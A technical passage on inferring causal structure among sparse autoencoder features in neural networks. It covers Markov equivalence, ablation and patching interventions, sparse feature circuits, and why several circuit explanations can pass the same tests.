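One graph put angels among the birds, probably because of their wings. Another made swimming pools and billiards children of a single "pool" feature. That grouping is wrong as a taxonomy of things in pictures, but its arrows may correctly describe the network's representation. The image model, CLIP, learned from pictures with captions, and Grandien and colleagues attribute the grouping to the shared word. They also found groups of features that were active together only by coincidence, which can't be justified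 in this way.

They describe the graphs as stable across seeds because the numbers of features and edges barely changed. For the TopK SAE, the graphs had 3,011 edges on average, with a standard deviation of 77. As with the fidelity score, similar totals do not show that different seeds produced the same edges.

### What the data can say about direction

If an arrow from A to B means only that A is the broader feature, we can read its direction from the on/off table. For example, every text about labradors is also about dogs, but not the reverse. Shen and colleagues' arrows are of this type, and don't mean that one feature produces the other.

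If the arrow means that A influences B, observational data determine the graph only up to Markov equivalence. For example, if A and C are related but independent once B is known, then A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C fit equally well, as do the three graphs over dog, labrador and barking in the background section.

The test for equivalence compares the graphs' connections and v-structures. It goes back to Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, and to Frydenberg, whom *Algebraic implicitization techniques in the graphical models program* (2026) also credits. Researchers usually report the result as a partly directed graph, which has an arrowhead only where all the equivalent graphs agree.

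The structure determines how many arrowheads all the equivalent versions of a graph share. In Zhang and colleagues' chain of ten latent variables, as in a latent tree, the versions share none, so even a perfect method would return nine lines without arrowheads. In their seesaw example, every arrowhead is shared, because the two tray balls are independent and both influence the seesaw, which is a v-structure. Reversing the arrow to the fourth ball would create more v-structures.

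Verma and Pearl also consider graphs in which only some variables are observable. This case is more realistic for SAE features, and it allows even more explanations, since a line between two features may represent an unobserved cause of both.

### Arrows within one layer

The order of a network's computation can rule out some directions, because a feature at layer 12 cannot influence one at layer 5 during the same pass. If A, B and C come from layers 5, 8 and 12, only A → B → C remains of the three graphs above. But something at layer 3 could influence both A and B without A influencing B, and the same independence would hold.

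Within one layer, this argument rules out arrows in either direction. An SAE computes all its features at a given token from the same activation vector, so no feature is an input to another. With TopK, one feature can displace another from the code, but this happens in the SAE, not in the network. An arrow from dog to barking at layer 12 therefore can't mean that the network computed the barking feature from the dog feature. The same applies to Causal Concept Graphs, which computes all the features for a prompt from one averaged vector. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that graphs across several layers may better reflect the computation.

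Such an arrow can still have one of several meanings:

- The texts relate the two concepts, as with dogs and barking.
- One concept includes the other, as with dog and labrador.
- An earlier layer computed something that both features depend on.
- The input is ambiguous. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found features for different meanings of "how" that were active together when the meaning was unclear.
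- The SAE created the relation, for example through absorption or by dividing a curved structure among several features.

A graph over the features can leave out the arrows if direction isn't needed. An undirected edge between "dog" and "barking" shows everything that the data from one layer support. The Ising couplings that Bhalla and colleagues used to group features are symmetric, so they have no direction. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a 2026 workshop paper by Zachary Maas, likewise connects two features if they help predict each other once the remaining features are known.

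### What to put in the report

For the dog example, a careful report might contain the following entries. The numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | 20,000 web texts, one token from each, layer 12 |
| Variables | Dog, labrador and barking features of one SAE, each on above a fixed threshold |
| Models compared | All DAGs over the three features, with no unobserved common causes |
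| Result | Dog – labrador and dog – barking, no arrowheads; three equivalent DAGs |
| Seeds | All three features reappear in 8 of 10 runs; dog – barking in all 8, dog – labrador in 5 |
| Thresholds | Dog – barking at all five settings, dog – labrador at three |
| Interpretation | Associations in this corpus; no claim about steps of computation |

The entry for seeds has two parts because an edge can disappear either when one of its features is missing or when both are present but not connected. If two features each reappear in 80% of runs, independently of each other, both are present in only 64%. An edge that appears whenever both features do would therefore still be missing from 36% of runs. The researcher should first match the features, as described in the section on stability, and then count edges only in runs that contain both. The thresholds to vary include the one that turns strengths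 into on/off values and the one that decides which connections count as edges.

The report should also give the number of edges expected by chance. The online post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* gives such counts for an SAE with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 27B. It fits an undirected graph to 30 random samples of text and repeats the analysis on shuffled data.

| Edge found in at least | Edges observed | Edges expected by chance |
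|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 204,609 | 196,273 |
| 2 samples | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| 5 samples | 15,165 | 1 |
| 30 samples | 302 | 0 |

About 148,000 edges appeared in exactly one of the 30 samples, fewer than the roughly 194,000 expected by chance, so finding an edge only once is no evidence of a real relation. The author adds that edges can be stable under resampling without the features being faithful to the network. All 30 samples also came from the same dataset. Maas's graphs from general web text and a biosecurity corpus shared only some of their structure, so a second corpus is a useful further test.

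Researchers should state a reason for each arrowhead. The reason may be a v-structure in the data, the order of the layers, a definition such as "broader than", or an assumption about noise variances. If the only reason is that the software returned a directed graph, they should remove the arrowhead and keep the line.

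## Testing the structure by intervening on the network

A better reason to draw an arrowhead is that changing one feature changes another. Psychologists who model an exam can't switch off a student's knowledge of fractions and have the student retake the exam. But a researcher can easily run a text through a neural network, run it again with any internal value changed and everything else held fixed, and compare the results.

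### Three ways to change a feature

Let z be a feature's strength on a text and d its direction. Researchers mostly use three interventions on the activation h:

- Ablation removes the feature by replacing h with h − zd. A milder version, mean ablation, sets the strength to its average over a dataset.
- Addition, or steering, replaces h with h + αd, where the researcher chooses α.
- Interchange, or activation patching, takes the feature's strength z′ from a run on another text and replaces h with h + (z′ − z)d.

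Suppose a language model has a dog feature at layer 5 and a barking feature at layer 8, and barking is always half as strong as dog. The order of the layers rules out an arrow from barking to dog. But a feature for animal words at layer 3 could influence both. Let its strength be A, and let the dog feature's strength be D = 2A. Three mechanisms for the barking strength B then give identical observations. On a text with A = 3, an ablation separates them:

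| Mechanism | Barking, normal run | Barking, dog set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| B = 0.5D | 3 | 0 |
| B = A | 3 | 3 |
| B = 0.25D + 0.5A | 3 | 1.5 |

If barking falls, there is an arrow from dog to barking, and the size of the fall shows how much of the association passes through that arrow.

However, part of a fall in barking's score can be an artifact. Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running sum, so whatever is in the sum at layer 5 is still there at layer 8 unless a later layer cancels it. If the dot product of barking's encoder weights and the dog direction is 0.1, removing a dog strength of 6 lowers barking's score by 0.6 even if no layer in between uses the dog feature. The researcher can compute this part of the fall from the weights and subtract it.

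### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built whole graphs by intervention. They trained SAEs at every layer of Pythia-70M on the attention outputs, the running sum and the outputs of the MLP (the part of a layer that contains its neurons). The SAEs fail to reconstruct between 1% and 15% of the variance. The graph includes what each SAE misses as an "error node", so it accounts for the full activation.

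One of their tasks was choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. For the inputs "The teacher" and "The teachers", the outcome is m = ln P(are) − ln P(is). To measure a feature's effect, they run "The teacher" with that feature set to its strength on "The teachers" and record the change in m. Doing this for every feature would take too long, so they estimate the effect from the gradient:

effect ≈ (strength on "The teachers" − strength on "The teacher") × ∂m/∂z.

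If the strength goes from 1 to 6 and the gradient is 0.2, the estimated effect is 5 × 0.2 = 1. This estimate assumes a straight-line response. For a more accurate estimate, the method averages the gradient at ten points between the two strengths. It keeps the nodes with effects above a threshold, then selects edges in a similar way.

To test the resulting circuit C, they mean-ablate every node outside it and compute its faithfulness,

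(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node ablated. Circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half of it.

This test runs the network, unlike the Causal Concept Graphs score. But it ablates only nodes, so a graph with the right nodes would get the same score even if its arrows were wrong. The circuits that people can read also account for less of the network's behavior than the headline result suggests. Marks and colleagues interpreted an 86-node circuit by hand for sentences in which a relative clause separates subject and verb. Its faithfulness was 0.21, so their account of how the model carries the subject's number past the clause covers about a fifth of the behavior.

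The circuits were still useful. In one experiment, a classifier learned to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. The researchers found 67 features in its circuit and ablated the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. On balanced data, the classifier's accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while its agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance.

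### How many interventions would settle the structure

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) answers this question for continuous latent variables that influence one another linearly and combine linearly into the observed variables. A small example, adapted from the paper, shows what interventions add. Let ε₁ and ε₂ be independent noise terms, and let p and s be the directions for dog and barking.

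- In one model, dog influences barking: D = ε₁ and B = D + ε₂. The activation is Dp + Bs, which equals ε₁(p + s) + ε₂s.
- In the rival, two independent features with strengths ε₁ and ε₂ have the directions p + s and s. The activation is again ε₁(p + s) + ε₂s.

Making dog more or less variable changes both models in the same way, but cutting barking off from its causes distinguishes them. In the model with the arrow, the activation then becomes ε₁p plus some multiple of s, while in the other model the dog noise still moves the activation along p + s.

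An intervention is "perfect" if it removes the influence of all of a variable's causes and "soft" if it only alters that influence. Squires and colleagues prove that one perfect intervention on each latent variable, together with data collected without intervention, is enough to determine the graph and the parameters, and that in the worst case one per variable is also necessary. One soft intervention per variable determines only which variables lie upstream of which. The researcher doesn't have to know which latent variable an intervention changed, but each intervention must change exactly one.

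Their theorem allows no more latent variables than observed ones, which rules out superposition. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) removes that limit for perfect interventions, provided the noise is not Gaussian. The proof uses cumulants, a family of statistics that begins with the mean and the variance. Cumulants of order 3(q − 1) are always enough for q latent variables, which means order 12,285 for 4,096 features, although typical directions need a much lower order. The solution is still unique only up to the ordering and scale of the latent variables. No number of soft interventions determines all the parameters.

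For a dictionary of 4,096 features, that means 4,096 perfect interventions. This is feasible on a network, but two obstacles remain. Features in the same layer are not inputs to one another, so the researcher has to intervene earlier in the network than the features whose relations are being tested. Requiring each intervention to change exactly one latent variable also comes close to assuming that the researcher already knows what the latent variables are. With the dictionary {p, q} from the background section, where q = p + r, ablating q on a text about labradors removes both "dog" and "labrador", but a researcher who trusts that dictionary would count this as a perfect intervention.

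### Why pushing along one direction is seldom clean

Even when the directions are right, intervening on one also changes the activation along any others that overlap with it. If the directions for dog and wolf have a cosine of 0.3, removing a dog strength of 5 also lowers the activation's component along the wolf direction by 1.5.

Miller and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average gap between an intervention's intended and actual effects on the output. The part of this limit that comes from the intervention is proportional to δ²S, where δ is the size of the intervention and S is the sum of a direction's squared cosines with all the others, averaged over the dictionary. For 65,536 directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, S is at least 27.4 however the directions are arranged. The sum can be this large even if each overlap is tiny, because it includes 65,535 of them.

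To see whether less overlap helps, they trained SAEs of this size with overlap penalties of different strengths. They inserted each SAE into the middle of Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. In each SAE they found 12 features for men's first names. They then swapped each name feature for each of the others in 30 word problems, which gave 3,960 tests.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
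|---|---|---|
| New name appears in the answer | 62.2% | 74.9% |
| Original wording preserved (0 to 1) | 0.763 | 0.773 |
| Change in the features used (0 means none) | 0.222 | 0.214 |

The model solved the problems about equally well in both cases. The improvement in names is substantial, but the other two differences are small, and two weaker penalties gave worse results than no penalty on both of those measures. The name in a word problem doesn't affect the answer, so correct arithmetic is weak evidence that the intervention changed nothing else. The researchers had also fine-tuned the model around the SAE, so the result shows that a network can be made easier to intervene on, but not that clean features can be found in an existing one.

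An intervention can also produce an activation that never occurs in the network's normal use. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a geometric proof. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc. Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the center and lies outside it. Almost any shape other than a box aligned with the axes has some pair of points for which this happens. They also found that three common methods, including simply replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, moved activations in real models away from their natural distribution.

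The dictionary {p, r} has this problem by construction. Ablating "labrador" on a labrador text turns p + r into p, which is what the network computes for a poodle. Ablating "dog" on the same text leaves only r, which no text produces, so the network's response may have little to do with how it handles dogs.

Such departures are harmless if the next weight matrix maps the unnatural part to zero, because the rest of the computation is then unaffected. Harmful departures activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs, and the output can still match the researcher's hypothesis. Grant and colleagues present a partial remedy as a first step. They add a training term that keeps altered activations close to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the interventions.

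### Are single features necessary?

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, chose the easiest case they could find, features that respond to a single word and its variants. Ablating such a feature should lower the model's score for that word. They ablated these features in seven combinations of model and SAE and compared the effect with that of ablating other features of similar strength. Ablating the single-word features lowered the word's score significantly more in 178 of 208 layers, after correction for multiple tests.

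The researchers had selected features whose directions resemble the word's own embedding (the vector that represents the word at the model's input), so this selection could explain some of the effect. When they compared these features with control features that resembled the embedding equally closely, the difference was still significant in eight of the nine cases they checked.

The effect of ablating a feature depends on the SAE. After an ablation, Cho and colleagues read the word's rank directly from the altered activation and counted the feature as replaceable if the rank no more than doubled. By this measure, 96–98% of features were replaceable in LlamaScope, a public collection of SAEs, compared with 62–71% in the GemmaScope collection on two Gemma 2 models. The paper presents this as a difference between SAEs on the same base model, but the LlamaScope results in its main table come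 from Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek model, so the base model may explain part of the gap. Comparisons within Gemma models are more informative. Across 627 matched pairs, ablating a word's feature had larger effects with BatchTopK SAEs than with GemmaScope ones, but an experiment that varied only the activation function gave the opposite result.

A graph built from single ablations can miss features that can replace each other. Suppose either of two features is enough to make a model write "dog". Removing either one alone has no effect, so the graph omits both, although removing them together would change the output. A missing arrow is therefore weaker evidence of no effect than an arrow is of an effect. The size of an effect also depends on where it is measured. In the Gemma models, ablations in early layers disturbed the following layers 4 to 16 times as much as late ones did, but changed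 the word's final score far less.

### Many explanations can pass the same tests

Interventions can also test a complete algorithm. Suppose a researcher thinks that a network computes the exclusive-or of A and B as "(A or B) and not (A and B)", and that a certain unit stores "A or B". The researcher runs the network on (1, 0) but gives this unit the value it has on (0, 0). If the hypothesis is right, the output should change from 1 to 0. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such interventions in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

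The exclusive-or network that Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively, described in the background section, shows how little a perfect score can exclude:

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Sub-networks that compute the function perfectly on their own | 85 |
| Readings of those sub-networks as logic gates | 45,543 |
| Placements of two candidate algorithms with perfect interchange accuracy | 159 |

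Some of these must be near-duplicates, since two sub-networks that differ by only one connection count separately. But the 159 placements include both algorithms.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the two hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one reading. Training a network on more functions at once, up to about four, reduced these numbers, presumably because it left fewer spare units. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid sub-networks.

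These networks are tiny, and an exhaustive search of a language model is impossible. But researchers also find rival causal graphs in language models when they change the units of the graph. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) revisited the subject–verb task of Marks and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B. It measured neurons inside the MLP, before the output matrix mixes them, and used a better method for estimating effects. About 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the model's ability to do the task. Circuits of SAE features were no smaller for the same faithfulness. The same behavior therefore has at least two compact causal graphs with different nodes.

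### When the alignment map does the work

A variable in an algorithm need not correspond to one neuron or one direction. Researchers therefore often learn an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activation into new coordinates. They exchange some of those coordinates between two runs, convert the result back and let the network continue. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The theorem makes a few further assumptions:

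- There are countably many possible inputs, as with text.
- Each layer's activation still determines the input.
- Each layer has activations that lead to every possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to accommodate the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the proof works because an activation that determines the input contains all the information any algorithm could need. A powerful enough map can compute the algorithm's output after the exchange, then choose an activation that makes the network produce that output. The map itself then carries out the algorithm, regardless of what the network does.

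In experiments, this worked even for networks that could not do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben met, and Ben gave the book to" with "Anna". The algorithm had one hidden variable, the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, Pythia models with random weights reached an interchange accuracy of 100%. With a linear map, only the fully trained model came close to 100%, and accuracy roughly followed the model's progress during training.

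However, the non-linear maps had low accuracy when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a researcher can use limited data to learn one that works on new inputs.

### Restrict the map, test more or accept several answers

One response is to allow only simple maps. Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the features linearly. Otherwise, they advise balancing the map's accuracy against its complexity, though they know of no principled rule for doing so. Restricting the map makes a perfect score harder to get, but the evidence for uniqueness then depends on the restriction. The restriction also leaves some ambiguities unresolved, since {p, r} and {p, q} are both linear.

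Another response is to demand more of each explanation. For example, the test with new names rejected maps that had passed with familiar ones. Méloux and colleagues suggest an explanation should account for all the network's internal states and give causal reasons for leaving components out. They doubt a preference for small circuits would be enough, because an entirely different explanation may be only one node larger.

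But more interventions can't settle every case. Ablating r on a labrador text changes p + r to p. In the rival dictionary, the same change is switching q off and p on. Both dictionaries can describe the same changes to the activation, and the network's response depends only on the activation, so every experiment will have the same result under either dictionary. The dictionaries differ only in which changes count as changing a single feature. A researcher can still prefer {p, r} because its single-feature changes have simpler effects, for example if barking depends on p but not on r. The report on the graph should present this as an argument from simplicity.

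Researchers can also accept several explanations. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may not need the only correct one. For example, a non-unique circuit was enough to help stop the classifier from relying on gender. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different entities but make the same predictions. Accepting several explanations means giving up the claim of uniqueness, which is reasonable if the researcher says so.

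### Which kind of uniqueness a feature circuit supports

A sparse feature circuit bears mainly on the uniqueness of the mechanism, one of the three meanings of uniqueness in the background section. It can rule out accounts in which a feature has no influence on the output, which no analysis of co-occurrence can do. It can't show that the remaining account is the only one, as the neuron circuits for the same task demonstrate. It also provides no evidence that another SAE would yield the same features, unless the researcher repeats the analysis with several SAEs. Nor can it show whether only one latent-variable model fits the data, because the method doesn't fit such a model.

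The researcher can make the narrower claim that the list of nodes with effects above the threshold is unique once the SAEs, the texts, the outcome, the replacement value for ablated features and the threshold are fixed. The researcher should report all five choices, because changing any of them can change the graph. Further tests include replacing the gradient estimates with real ablations for the nodes and edges that matter most, ablating pairs of features to look for substitutes, and building a neuron circuit of the same size for comparison. If the neuron circuit is equally faithful, the arrows between SAE features give one of at least two workable accounts of the mechanism.
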